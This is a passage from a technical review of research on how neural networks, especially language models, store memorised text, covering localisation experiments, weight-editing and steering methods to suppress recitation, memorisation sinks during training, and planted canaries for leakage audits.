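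Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, looked inside the network. They gave 10% of the training images a wrong label and trained image classifiers until they had memorised nearly all of the wrong labels. For each of 1,000 mislabelled and 1,000 correctly labelled images, they then switched off the most important neurons one by one until the prediction changed. (In most layers, a "neuron" here means a channel, a group of units that detect the same feature across the image.)

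Researchers had to remove an average of 5.1 neurons to change the prediction for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. Accuracy on the other training images was also about 10% higher after the removals for mislabelled images than after those for correctly labelled ones. The neurons were scattered over many layers, and the same layers tended to matter for both kinds of image. In another experiment, the team reset one layer at a time and retrained it using only correctly labelled images. For most layers, the network still gave the memorised wrong labels afterwards, so those layers were not essential to the memorisation.

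This is the closest parallel to the random strings in Ghosal and colleagues' experiment, because the arbitrary memories were easier to remove and removing them did less harm. But the neuron count is weaker evidence for separate storage than it seems. A mislabelled picture of a cat still looks like a cat, so what the network has learned about cats favours the correct label. Slightly disturbing the memorised exception may be enough to restore that label. Changing the prediction for a correctly labelled cat meant overcoming the same general knowledge, which takes more neurons and does more damage. The difference would therefore appear even if the exception relied on the network's general features.

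### General mechanisms behind memorised noise

Later work on language tasks found that even memorised wrong labels depend on much of the network. In *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, Dankers and Titov (2024) fine-tuned four 12-layer language models on 12 classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a film review, after changing the labels of 15% of the training examples. They then replaced layers of each model with the corresponding layers of a copy trained on the correct labels.

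Replacing one layer usually made the model forget fewer than 15% of the wrong labels. In the two tasks that Dankers and Titov describe in detail, undoing the memorisation completely required replacing 7 to 10 layers. Early layers mattered more overall, although later layers became more important in tasks where the model was better at classifying new examples. The internal representation of a mislabelled example moved layer by layer from its true class towards the assigned one.

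Memorisation was therefore spread through the network, but replacing layers did almost no harm to the correctly labelled examples, where the average error was 0.3%. A memory spread over many layers can still be removed without much damage, at least when a matching model without the memory can supply the replacements. Dankers and Titov caution that memorising wrong labels may not affect a model in the same way as memorising long passages verbatim.

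Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, give the most detailed account of how a memory can build on a general ability. They trained small transformers from scratch on two tasks, with wrong answers in 5% of the training examples. One task was adding two four-digit numbers, and the other was answering questions that required combining two facts, such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?"

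By step 4,000, the addition model gave the correct sum for nearly all the training examples that had wrong answers, although it had never been trained on those correct sums. It began to give the wrong answers only after step 5,000. Even then, it appeared to compute the correct sum first. When Du and colleagues applied the logit lens to the third of its four layers, the lens gave the correct first digit for about 50% of these examples and the memorised one for about 10%. In the final layer, the figures were close to 0% and 100%.

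The second task let Du and colleagues test whether the memory depends on the general method. The model has to identify Adam's mentor to answer the question about Adam by reasoning, but not to recall a memorised wrong answer. They trained linear classifiers to detect the mentor's identity in the residual stream, then removed the directions that the classifiers relied on. As expected, this sharply reduced the model's ability to answer new questions. It also caused a smaller but still substantial drop in recall of the memorised wrong answers, so the model was using a step of its reasoning as a cue for recall.

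In the addition model, recall of memorised wrong answers depended only partly on the heads used for addition. The heads that read the first digit of each number were essential for working out the first digit of the sum, but disabling them affected recall less. Disabling the heads that read the second digits reduced recall by a similar amount but barely affected addition. Recall therefore relied on a wider range of cues than addition did, and losing any one of them reduced it only moderately.

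These results count against the simple view that natural text is entangled with general abilities while arbitrary data are stored separately. If a memorised wrong sum depends on the mechanisms for addition, a random string might depend on general mechanisms too. For example, Nguyen and colleagues' models used the same attention heads for every random sequence. Random strings could still be less entangled than wrong sums, because a wrong sum, unlike a random string, comes with an ordinary question that the model knows how to answer.

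Du and colleagues also found that a memory can depend on a general ability that works without the memory. In the addition model, memorising a wrong sum slightly changed how existing MLP neurons responded to that example. One neuron normally responded strongly to sums between 7,000 and 9,000. For 3536 + 4028, which the training data gave as 6108 instead of 7564, its activation fell from 2.07 to 0.18 after memorisation, while its response to most other sums stayed much the same.

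The team then replaced the activations of MLP layers with those from an earlier checkpoint, which could already add but had not yet memorised the wrong answers. Recall of the wrong answers dropped sharply, while accuracy on new sums was 100%. The model used the same neurons for memorisation and addition, but the memorised answers could be removed without harming addition. Similarly, the damage in Ghosal and colleagues' experiment may come partly from switching neurons off, and restoring their earlier activations might have done less harm.

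That remedy needs a checkpoint from before the model memorised the text. It worked for addition because the model learned the general rule first and the exceptions later. Ghosal and colleagues' model memorised its repeated stories while it was still learning to predict stories, so any checkpoint with the general ability would also have memorised some of the repeated text.

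## Can memorised natural text be isolated after training?

Engineers can stop a trained language model from reciting most of its memorised natural text, but its general predictions become moderately worse. No one has shown that the text is gone from the weights afterwards. The most striking results come from removing the parts of the weights that the model hardly uses on most text. This method does not search for any particular passage, and unlike restoring earlier activations, it needs no checkpoint from before the model memorised anything.

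### Sharp for one example, flat on average

The method comes from Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. Curvature measures how steeply the loss climbs as the weights move away from their trained values. For a small shift from a point where the loss is at its lowest:

rise in loss ≈ ½ × curvature × shift²

A direction is a combination of weight changes in fixed proportions, usually involving many weights at once. Earlier work found that the loss on a memorised example curves very sharply in some directions, because even a slight change to the weights along them stops the model from recognising the example. Merullo and colleagues add that these sharp directions differ between memorised examples.

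Suppose that a dataset has 1,000 examples and the model has memorised one of them. All 1,000 rely on a shared direction, perhaps one that helps with grammar, where the curvature is 1. Only the memorised example relies on a private direction, where its curvature is 100. A shift of 0.1 along each direction has these effects:

| Direction | Rise in loss on the memorised example | Average rise over all 1,000 examples |
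|---|---|---|
| Shared | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Private | 0.5 | 0.0005 |

The private direction is 100 times as sharp as the shared one for the memorised example, but only a tenth as sharp on average. Removing the directions that are flattest on average should therefore harm memorised examples much more than anything else. But if copies of the memorised example made up 5% of the dataset, the average curvature of its private direction would be 5, and the method would keep that direction.

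*Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026) develops a theory of curvature and memorisation in the simpler setting of high-dimensional linear regression.

### How K-FAC orders the weights

A complete table of curvatures needs a row and a column for every weight, which is impossible for a model with billions of them. K-FAC (Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature), a shortcut that researchers devised to speed up training, estimates the table for one weight matrix at a time from two much smaller ones:

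A = average of a aᵀ

G = average of g gᵀ

curvature ≈ G ⊗ A

Here a is the input to the weight matrix, g is the gradient of the loss at its output, and ⊗ multiplies every entry of G by every entry of A. The eigenvectors of A are directions in the input, and each one's eigenvalue measures how strong the inputs are in that direction. The eigenvectors and eigenvalues of G describe the gradients in the same way. Pairing one direction from each gives a component of the weight matrix, and the component's curvature is the product of the two eigenvalues.

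For example, take a small matrix where G has eigenvalues 4 and 1, and A has eigenvalues 3 and 0.5. The four components have curvatures of 12, 3, 2 and 0.5, which add up to 17.5. The edit keeps components in descending order of curvature until they account for 60% of the total, or 10.5. The first component alone exceeds this threshold, so the edit sets the other three to zero.

For OLMo-2 7B, Merullo and colleagues estimated A and G from about 20 million tokens of training text. They used a list of memorised passages to choose which layers to edit, but did not need one to estimate A and G.

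Memorised text uses the flat directions more than other text does, but both kinds of text use them. At the MLP input in layer 22, the flattest half of the directions responded 23% more strongly to memorised text than to other text. The sharpest tenth responded 26% more strongly to other text.

### Results on OLMo-2

The team edited MLP matrices in layers 23 to 25 of the 32-layer model. They tested the edited model on 500 memorised sequences from the training corpus, giving it 64 tokens of each and checking the next 48. They also tested it on 512 historical quotations, where it had to supply the last eight tokens. To measure how much the edit damaged the model overall, they used perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits. A perplexity of 19 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing between 19 equally likely tokens.

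| OLMo-2 7B | Corpus text recited exactly | Quotations recited exactly | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| SVD edit | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |

The rise in perplexity from 19.0 to 22.8 is about a quarter of a bit per token. After the edit, the model could no longer continue the witches' chant from *Macbeth* and instead repeated "toil and trouble". It still recited the preamble to the US Constitution, and it recited the opening of *Harry Potter* almost correctly, but placed Privet Drive in London. Very famous passages may survive because so many documents quote them that their directions do not look flat.

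The quotations are probably a better test of prose than the memorised corpus text, because the paper's randomly chosen examples of that text include HTML tutorials, a page of Spanish verbs and a run of numbers, as well as Bible verses and a line of Emily Dickinson.

The SVD edit uses singular value decomposition to break a weight matrix into components, then removes the ones that contribute least to the matrix, ignoring curvature. On this model it worked about as well as the curvature edit, so the curvature edit's success is not strong evidence for the theory behind it. On the one-billion-parameter version, the curvature edit did better, leaving 28% of quotations intact compared with 40% for SVD. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the two methods rank components in partly the same order.

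General damage to the model could also explain some of the drop in recitation. A useful control would be a random edit to the same layers, chosen to raise perplexity by the same amount.

### Reasoning survives but facts and arithmetic suffer

Merullo and colleagues also ran the edited model on standard tests and compared its scores with those of the original.

| Ability | Share of the original score that remained |
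|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

On one exam, the model's score on mathematics questions fell from 23% to 16%, while its score on computer science questions stayed at 26%. In a word problem about sheep, its reasoning steps were exactly the same as before, but it added 20, 80 and 160 incorrectly, getting 220 instead of 260.

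Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It dropped by 78% for the chief executives of companies but hardly changed for the largest cities of countries. This is what we would expect from averaging curvature over examples, since few examples use the direction for a fact that few texts mention. The edit therefore seems to separate widely used parts of the weights from narrowly used ones, which hold more than verbatim text. The loss of arithmetic is harder to interpret. The model may have memorised its sums, or precise calculation may need specialised directions that are not memories.

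### BalancedSubnet

*Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* (Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues, 2024) introduced BalancedSubnet, a method for removing a given list of passages from a model. It trains a mask over individual weights to find a small set that produces those passages, with a penalty for choosing weights that matter for other text. It then sets the chosen weights to zero.

Pythia-6.9B had memorised 89% of one set of sequences. Without the penalty, the method cut this share to 3.2% but raised perplexity from 19.5 to 29.4. With the penalty, it cut the share to 6.5% and raised perplexity only to 22.7. Hard Concrete, a pruning method that switches off whole neurons, did worse than the penalised method on both measures, leaving 13.7% memorised and raising perplexity to 27.0. Much of the damage from a removal, including in the TinyStories comparison, may therefore come from a crude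 choice of what to remove.

Merullo and colleagues used BalancedSubnet to remove 500 memorised corpus sequences from a model. This also stopped the model from reciting nearly all of another 500 that they tested, but the model still recited 60% of the quotations. The removed weights were evidently not specific to the 500 targeted sequences, yet reciting many of the quotations did not depend on them. The edited model also responded to many memorised prompts by repeating the word "measure", so it must still have distinguished those prompts from ordinary text.

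BalancedSubnet harmed factual recall and arithmetic less than the curvature edit did. On a set of grade-school word problems, the original model scored 67.5%, the BalancedSubnet version 61.0% and the curvature-edited version 44.7%. On PopQA, a test of factual recall, the scores were 81%, 78% and 60%, in the same order. The curvature edit's wider reach therefore came with larger losses in these abilities, which perplexity does not reveal.

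Sakarvadia and colleagues also tested BalancedSubnet on sequences they had planted in small four-layer models. In one experiment, they randomly altered some of the tokens in Wikipedia passages. The method removed all the altered passages that the model had memorised, and perplexity rose only from 56.9 to 57.2. This fits the idea that arbitrary content can be removed with little harm to the model, but the model had memorised just 13% of those passages, so there was little to remove.

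### Image models with random labels

Merullo and colleagues applied the same edit to image classifiers they had trained with random labels on 10% of the pictures. The edit reduced the share of those pictures given the memorised label from 82% to 3.5%, and raised the share given the correct label from 10.5% to 66.5%. Accuracy on new pictures rose from 67.0% to 71.7%, still below the 77.2% reached by a classifier trained without random labels.

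In this case the edit removed memories and improved the model, whereas in OLMo-2 it made general predictions worse. One reason may be that a random label conflicts with the classifier's general knowledge, which points to the correct label, as in Maini and colleagues' experiments. A memorised sentence is consistent with a model's knowledge of English. It follows the same grammar as other sentences and may state a fact that other texts repeat, so the weights that store it can also be useful for other text.

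A random label also contains less information, since choosing one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories takes about 10 bits, while a memorised passage can take hundreds. The image results suggest that arbitrary memories separate cleanly, but random labels are more like random strings than prose. Merullo and colleagues did not plant random strings in a language model, so they could not compare such strings directly with natural text.

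### Locating planted and naturally memorised text

Methods for finding where a model stores a text are hard to test because nobody knows the right answer. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) created a case where they knew the location. They took 156 sentences that the models had not seen, defining things that became prominent in 2021, such as a new coronavirus variant. For each sentence, they picked 0.1% of a model's MLP neurons at random and trained only those neurons' outgoing weights until the model had memorised the sentence.

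Hard Concrete performed best of the five localisation methods tested. When limited to selecting 0.5% of the neurons in each layer, it found 82% of the right ones in Pythia-6.9B, compared with 0.5% for random selection. Testing neurons one at a time worked much less well in large models. In GPT-2-XL, it found 32% of the right neurons, while Hard Concrete, which considers many neurons together, found 68%.

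So localisation methods work when a memory is confined to a few neurons. The planted sentences were ordinary prose, but their location was artificial. The benchmark therefore does not test whether natural text is harder to locate than random strings, or whether ordinary training would confine either to a few neurons.

For a second benchmark, Chang and colleagues used sequences that the models had memorised in ordinary training, with 32-token prompts and 48-token continuations. They switched off the neurons located for one sequence and checked the effect on that sequence, on the other memorised sequences and on general text. These are the results with 0.5% of neurons switched off in every layer but the lowest:

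| Model and method | Drop in accuracy on the target sequence | Drop on other memorised sequences | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL, Hard Concrete | 57 points | 5 points | 0.11 |
| Pythia-6.9B, Hard Concrete | 58 points | 15 points | 0.52 |
| Pythia-6.9B, integrated gradients | 32 points | 5 points | 0.37 |

The 58-point drop may be close to complete forgetting. The model initially predicted nearly every token correctly, so after the drop it still got about 42% right when given the true preceding text. Models often do as well on text they have never seen.

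The methods did not isolate single sequences, however. In GPT-2-XL, removing the neurons for one mailing address damaged recall of other addresses, with similar interference between poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Chang and colleagues could not tell whether the method was imprecise or the model used the same neurons for related texts. Since general perplexity changed little, memorised passages may be more entangled with one another than with the model's ability to predict ordinary text.

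Recall was also spread across the network's layers. In GPT-2-XL, switching off about 300 neurons across 47 layers erased more of the target sequence than switching off the same number in any single layer, except one near the bottom. Switching off neurons in that layer also badly damaged the other memorised sequences.

### Prompts that recover removed text

Even after a model stops reproducing a passage, a different prompt may bring it back. Huang and colleagues tested this on GPT-Neo 125M with three removal methods. Gradient ascent trains the model to raise its loss on the passage. Sparse fine-tuning, which Stoehr and colleagues used, changes only a small share of the weights. Neuron pruning switches off the located neurons.

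For each passage, the team made about 1,000 variants of the original 50-token prompt. Some variants began or ended at a different point in the passage, and others replaced a word with a similar one. The team recorded the longest run of the memorised continuation that any variant produced, up to 50 tokens.

| Removal method | Original prompt | Best shifted prompt | Best reworded prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
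| Gradient ascent | 19 tokens | 35 tokens | 31 tokens |
| Sparse fine-tuning | 23 tokens | 36 tokens | 34 tokens |
| Neuron pruning | 4 tokens | 14 tokens | 11 tokens |

With gradient ascent and sparse fine-tuning, the share of passages the model could recite in full rose from 22% to 56%. A model that no longer stored a passage would almost never produce 50 exact tokens of it in response to a reworded prompt, although taking the best of 1,000 attempts always lengthens the match somewhat and some shifted prompts contain part of the continuation.

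Neuron pruning held up better, but the pruned model often produced repetitive text. Merullo and colleagues later ran the shifted-prompt test on their edited model. Shifting the prompts raised the average match from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens after the curvature edit, and from 4.6 to 9.8 after BalancedSubnet. Both edits are therefore harder to get around than gradient ascent or sparse fine-tuning, though neither fully prevents extraction.

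### Steering, head pruning and output vector editing

Three studies from 2026 suppress recitation by quite different means. Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, leave the weights alone and correct the model's activations as it writes. They first compare the model with a reference model that has had less exposure to the memorised text:

signal at a token = log P(token) under the model − log P(token) under the reference

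If a model has memorised "Alice's phone number is 555-0142", the signal is near zero at "is", to which both models assign high probability, and high at the digits. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the top tenth of positions accounted for 30% to 89% of the total positive signal. This supports the view that a model needs memory to predict only some of the words in a passage.

The signal is used to calculate two directions in the residual stream at one layer, a probe u and a steer v. During writing, the method corrects the stream h only where the probe responds strongly:

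new h = h − β(u·h)v if |u·h| is above a threshold; otherwise h stays the same

β sets the strength of the correction. On Pythia-6.9B, the share of memorised sequences fell from 89.3% to 7.0%, but perplexity rose by half, from 19.5 to 29.2. Requiring the probe to respond at two tokens in a row reduces the damage. In a test on Pythia-2.8B, that version cut recitation from 67% to 18% while perplexity rose from 22.4 to 24.0. The single-token version cut recitation to 14%, with a perplexity of 24.9.

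Zhang, Shang and Li also reran BalancedSubnet on Pythia-6.9B and found that it left 87% of the sequences memorised, whereas Sakarvadia and colleagues had reported 6.5%. BalancedSubnet's performance evidently depends a lot on the settings, so rankings of these methods are unreliable.

Pruning attention heads can leave a model's measured performance almost unchanged. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro removed 374 of the 1,024 attention heads in Pythia-6.9B, choosing heads that the model did not need for Wikipedia text. With 32-token prompts, the pruned model recited 3,500 of 20,000 memorised sequences, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text improved slightly, from 6.9 to 6.7. When they instead chose heads by testing how well the model predicted the last word of a passage, they removed only 244, and the model still recited 7,222 sequences.

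Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, edit a neuron's output instead of switching the neuron off. They locate MLP neurons that promote a word in the memorised continuation, then alter each neuron's outgoing weights to lower that word's score while changing other words' scores as little as possible. In one example, editing a neuron's output stopped a model from continuing the first sentence of *Pride and Prejudice*, while switching the same neuron off did not.

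The researchers tested 634 continuations of 20 tokens that OLMo-7B could recite at least approximately. They counted a continuation as recoverable if any of 21 outputs, produced with several ways of choosing tokens, came close to it. With up to five edits per passage, 24% remained recoverable, or 15% if only the model's most probable output was counted. With up to 20 edits, only 2% remained recoverable across the 21 outputs.

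When Hakimi and colleagues edited one passage at a time, they found little damage on broad tests but considerable damage to predictions of the same words in other text. Five edits spoiled 19% of these predictions, and 20 edits spoiled 53%. Damage also accumulated as they removed more passages. With five edits per passage, perplexity rose from 16.6 to 17.9 after 50 passages and averaged 69.5 after 100, though the average after 100 concealed enormous variation with the order of the edits. An older method, REVS, did far less damage after 100 passages but left 26% of them recoverable, compared with 4% for output vector editing. On the three other models in the study, however, REVS suppressed more text than output vector editing.

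### What successful removal proves

A successful removal proves that recall depended on the part of the model that engineers changed, but the text may have been stored partly or wholly elsewhere. To recite a passage, the model must recognise the prompt, retrieve the words and turn them into predictions, and an edit can interrupt any of these steps.

Suppressing recitation does not reveal where a text is stored, because interventions in many different parts of a model work. Merullo and colleagues edited MLP layers about three-quarters of the way up the network. Most of Hakimi and colleagues' edits were in the last eight layers, while Eichin and colleagues stopped recitation by removing a tiny fraction of the weights, mainly in the lower layers. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro removed only attention heads, and different sets of heads worked. Zhang, Shang and Li changed no weights at all, so every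 memorised passage was still in the model when it stopped reciting them.

Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have removed memories completely, and they expect that some could resurface after further training. Hakimi and colleagues also distinguish suppression from removal. Comparing the edited model with one that had never trained on the memorised passage would give stronger evidence of removal. If the passage had been removed, the two models would have similar losses on it across many different prompts and would need about as many new exposures to memorise it.

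The evidence counts against the strongest form of entanglement, in which removing memorised prose would also remove a model's command of language. OLMo-2 stopped reciting most of the quotations but could still reason about as well as before. The other things it lost were mostly specific knowledge, such as rare facts and sums. Memorised natural text therefore seems partly separable from general language ability, but much less separable from other specific knowledge.

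## Can training confine memorised text to its own neurons?

Training can confine much of the memory of a repeated text to neurons that engineers set aside for it. Switching those neurons off afterwards does little harm to the model's other predictions. This suggests that memorised prose is entangled with general language ability at least partly because of how models are ordinarily trained. But these experiments change how a model trains, so they do not show how ordinary models store text.

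### Gradient masking

The most direct approach is gradient masking, which controls which parts of a network each piece of training data can change. *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes the general technique. It multiplies each example's gradients by a mask, usually of ones, which let an update through, and zeros, which block it.

Ghosal and colleagues applied this technique to TinyStories, with some stories repeated. They divided the neurons in each MLP layer into a memorisation group and a general group. Training on repeated stories updated only the memorisation group, and training on stories that appeared once updated only the general group. Both groups still contributed to every prediction.

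The model trained this way predicted unseen stories much worse than a normally trained one, even with all its neurons in place. Its general neurons had learned nothing from the repeated stories. Switching off the memorisation neurons made its predictions of unseen stories even worse, and this damage grew as training went on.

Ghosal and colleagues attribute the second fault to co-adaptation, in which neurons come to depend on each other even though they train on different data. Suppose a model's output is the sum of g from the general neurons and m from the memorisation neurons. Training on a repeated story raises m to 0.5. Ordinary stories need an output of 1, and m already supplies half, so the general neurons learn g = 0.5. Switching off the memorisation neurons then leaves an output of 0.5 instead of the 1 that ordinary stories need. A model that never trained on the repeated story would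 have learned g = 1.

Ghosal and colleagues prove a version of this for a two-layer linear network in which only the second layer trains. The network sees the memorised example once, then takes about N training steps on other examples. The theorem compares this network, after the removal of its memorisation neurons, with one that never saw the example:

difference in output ≥ N × γ × (1 − γ)^N × c² × length of the input

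Here γ is the learning rate and c, which must be above zero, is the smallest overlap between the features of any two examples. The overlap matters because general neurons can come to depend on memorisation neurons only if the memorisation neurons respond to ordinary text. This co-adaptation should therefore be weaker for random strings than for stories, if the strings share fewer features with ordinary text.

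The paper concludes that co-adaptation increases with further training, as it did in the experiment. The theorem only partly supports this, because its lower bound grows for about 1/γ steps, or 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, and then shrinks towards zero.

Later versions of gradient masking largely avoid both faults. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, switch off the designated parameters while the model trains on some of the other text, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. They used this method to remove knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. The method slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 6%. The edited model needed 350 steps of fine-tuning to relearn biology, as many as a model trained without articles on biology and related subjects. When a standard method was used to remove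 biology after training, the model needed only 50 steps to relearn it.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) also let some of the designated text update the shared parameters, which addresses the first fault. They trained models with 50 million to five billion parameters. In a test on children's stories, the shared part of a small model predicted general stories as well as an ordinary model that had completed 94% of its training. However, both methods isolate whole subjects or languages, and neither study tested verbatim passages.

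### How memorisation sinks work

Ghosal and colleagues designed memorisation sinks, or MemSinks, to let a model learn from repeated text while keeping the memory of its exact wording separate. The method works as follows:

1. Divide the neurons in each MLP layer into shared neurons, which are always on, and a pool of sink neurons.
2. Give each training sequence an identifier, such as its number in the dataset or a hash of its tokens.
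3. Use the identifier to choose a pseudo-random subset of the pool. The same identifier always gives the same subset, so every repetition of a story switches on the same sinks.
4. Train on the sequence with the shared neurons and its own sinks on, and all other sinks off. The update can change both groups.
5. After training, switch off the whole pool.

In the TinyStories model, 70% of the neurons were shared, and each sequence used 30% of the sinks. Each layer had about 2,870 shared neurons and 1,230 sinks, with about 370 sinks active for any one story. Two stories have about 110 sinks in common on average, so no story has sinks of its own, and only its combination of sinks is distinctive.

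The shared neurons learn from every story, which avoids the first fault of gradient masking. They also can't rely much on any one sink, since each sink is off for most stories. Maini and colleagues had earlier used a similar method in image classifiers, where switching off the example-specific neurons cut accuracy on mislabelled CIFAR-10 training images from 99% to 3%.

### The learning-and-forgetting cycle

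Repeated stories update the shared neurons as well as the sinks, so the procedure doesn't force memories into the sinks. Ghosal and colleagues attribute the separation to a cycle of learning and forgetting, in which the model improves on a repeated story each time it appears, then partly forgets it while training on other text. Any other sequence can disturb what the shared neurons store about the story, but only sequences that activate a sink can disturb what that sink stores.

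For example, suppose each appearance of a story adds 1 unit of memory to both the shared neurons and the sinks, and any other sequence erases 0.02 units from the neurons it uses. If 40 other sequences come between appearances, the shared neurons lose 0.8 units and keep 0.2. A typical sink is on for only 12 of the 40, so it loses 0.24 units and keeps 0.76.

The difference then grows, because once the sinks predict the story well, its loss is low and further appearances barely change the shared neurons. Meanwhile, other text keeps overwriting whatever those neurons still store about the story.

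To observe the cycle, the team trained models on TinyStories with one sequence repeated every 40 steps. Late in normal training, the loss on this sequence still rose and fell sharply between appearances. With sinks, the loss fluctuated less and stayed lower. Eichin and colleagues found separate evidence of the cycle in Pythia, where other training data constantly overwrite frequently repeated passages.

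Ghosal and colleagues also offer a proof that memory accumulates in the sinks, but it has a gap. To guarantee a minimum amount of memory in the sinks, they need to know the most that other sequences can erase. That depends on the largest similarity between those sequences and the memorised one, but the proof uses the smallest.

The proof also assumes that the memorised next token is never the right one in any other sequence. This is unrealistic for prose, where similar contexts in other sentences often lead to the same word and reinforce it. The cycle should therefore mainly erase words that other text does not reinforce. If so, the sinks would hold the unusual words of a passage, while the shared neurons would keep the predictable ones as general patterns of English. This remains a conjecture because the experiments did not measure losses on predictable and unusual words separately.

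### Results on repeated stories

With the sinks turned off, the TinyStories model predicted unseen stories about as well as a normally trained model, and better than a model trained without the repeated stories. It therefore kept what it had learned about stories in general from the repeated ones. Turning off the sinks also gave a better trade-off between forgetting stories and damaging the model than either of the two methods Ghosal and colleagues had used to remove stories from an ordinary model.

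Turning off the sinks did not fully remove the memorised stories. A normally trained model had a loss near zero on these repeated stories. The model trained with sinks, once they were turned off, had about 66% of the loss of a model that had not memorised the stories. If the loss without memorisation were 3 bits per token, the loss with the sinks off would be about 2, so the shared neurons would still be lowering it by roughly 1 bit per token. The loss with the sinks off was still rising late in training, as expected if other text was slowly overwriting the memory in the shared neurons.

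Further tests on TinyStories showed when the method works:

- **Share of sinks in use:** Switching on 30% of the sinks for each sequence worked best. At 70%, the sinks no longer isolated the memories well, probably because too many other sequences disturbed them.
- **Model size:** The sinks isolated memories in models of every size tested, but they cost smaller models more in general predictions.
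- **Wrong identifiers:** The method still worked when up to 10% of a story's appearances had the wrong identifier. At 50%, it isolated the memories much less well.

Ghosal and colleagues then trained a 360-million-parameter model on one billion tokens and a 1.7-billion-parameter model on two billion. Most of the text came from SlimPajama, a large general collection, but they added 5,000 repeated TinyStories. With the sinks off, the gap in loss between repeated and unseen stories was at least 50% smaller than after normal training. The models also predicted unseen stories at least as well as a model trained on each story once.

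These models had far more capacity to memorise, relative to their training data, than most language models do. The larger one trained on little more than one token per parameter, far fewer than the *Hubble* models. The experiments also measured loss and did not test whether specially chosen prompts could extract the stories.

### Switching off a single source

The first version of the method removed everything in the sinks at once, and Ghosal and colleagues left the removal of one chosen sequence to future work. The same team took this up in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026). They trained a one-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia and gave each of the roughly six million articles a set of sinks based on its title. Each MLP layer had 500 shared neurons and 8,000 sinks, and 100 of the sinks were active for any given article.

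Two articles share only about one sink on average. But about 75,000 articles use each sink, so even here an article does not have neurons to itself.

To make the model behave as if it had never seen an article, the team switched on the sinks of the most similar other article instead of the article's own. They tested the model's knowledge with fill-in-the-blank questions, comparing the probability it gave the right answer with those it gave plausible wrong ones. They also trained a model without those articles for comparison.

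| Type of fact | Model trained without the article | Original model with the article's sinks off |
|---|---|---|
| Found only in that article, and not inferable | Does not know it | Mostly loses it |
| Found only in that article, but inferable from other knowledge | Knows it | Keeps it |
| Found in several articles | Knows it | Keeps it |

Two methods that removed an article by further training damaged facts in related articles about as fast as facts in the article itself. The sinks did not measurably reduce general ability. Across four standard tests, the model with sinks averaged 56.0%, compared with 55.5% for an ordinary model of the same size.

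This experiment tested knowledge of facts, and a second one came closer to testing verbatim memory. Ghosal and colleagues trained a model on general web text and all seven *Harry Potter* books, with one set of sinks for the books. When they turned those sinks off, the model's loss on the books matched that of a model never trained on them.

The team then tried to recover the books in two ways. They ran an automated search for prompts that would make the model produce passages, which worked about as well as it did on the model that had never seen the books. They also fine-tuned both models on part of the books, and the models' predictions of the rest improved at a similar rate. When the team had instead trained an ordinary model further to forget the books, fine-tuning reversed the forgetting within ten steps.

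This is the strongest evidence so far that sinks can isolate natural text, and it partly fills the gap left by the first study. But the model may not have memorised much of the books verbatim, which would make them easier to hide. When it was given the start of the first sentence with the *Harry Potter* sinks on, it produced garbled text about Hogwarts and Dudley instead of the real continuation.

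Switching to other sinks also leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who has the weights and knows which sinks belong to the books could switch them back on. Engineers could set those sinks to zero permanently, but the recovery tests used switching. On the Wikipedia model, deleting one article's sinks would also remove about one of the 100 sinks that each other article uses, and these losses would add up over many deletions.

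*Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025) describes a related design, in which a model retrieves a small set of extra parameters for each document. It retrieves the same parameters for similar documents, so training on unrelated text rarely overwrites them.

### The need to recognise copies

Both versions of the method depend on giving repeated text the same identifier. This is easy for exact copies, because identical tokens always produce the same hash. A copy that differs by even one token has a different hash and switches on a different set of sinks. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye found that near-copies are common in the Pile, so inconsistent identifiers could easily exceed the 10% that the sinks tolerated in the TinyStories test. Grouping documents by source or topic would help, but engineers must choose the groups before training, and Ghosal and colleagues have no method yet for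 removing text that does not match one of them.

Famous passages are even harder to confine, because people quote them in many unrelated documents. The Wikipedia model kept facts that several articles shared, which is desirable for facts. A much-quoted lyric or opening sentence would probably stay in the shared neurons for the same reason after engineers switched off the sinks for its song or book.

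## What do planted synthetic sequences show about real text?

Planted sequences, or canaries, set a reliable minimum on how much a training procedure can leak. They are a fair guide to secrets that look like them, such as account numbers, but a poor guide to prose. Whether natural-looking or random-looking canaries leak more depends on the test, and the same planted code can look forgotten or fully exposed after the same number of copies.

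### Why auditors plant canaries

Auditors rarely know how often a model trained on a real phone number. When they plant synthetic sequences, called canaries, they choose the text, the number of copies and their position. They also keep similar strings out of the training data to measure how well the model predicts strings it hasn't trained on.

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, used canaries with fixed wording and a random part, such as "The random number is" followed by nine digits. They planted one in five megabytes of financial news and trained a small recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, on the text. The model gave the planted canary the highest probability of the billion possible versions. Its codelength was 14.6 bits (shorter means more probable), compared with 18.6 for the runner-up, which differed by one digit.

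### Exposure

Carlini and colleagues measure memorisation of a canary by ranking every string that could have filled the random part, from most to least probable according to the model:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the planted string)

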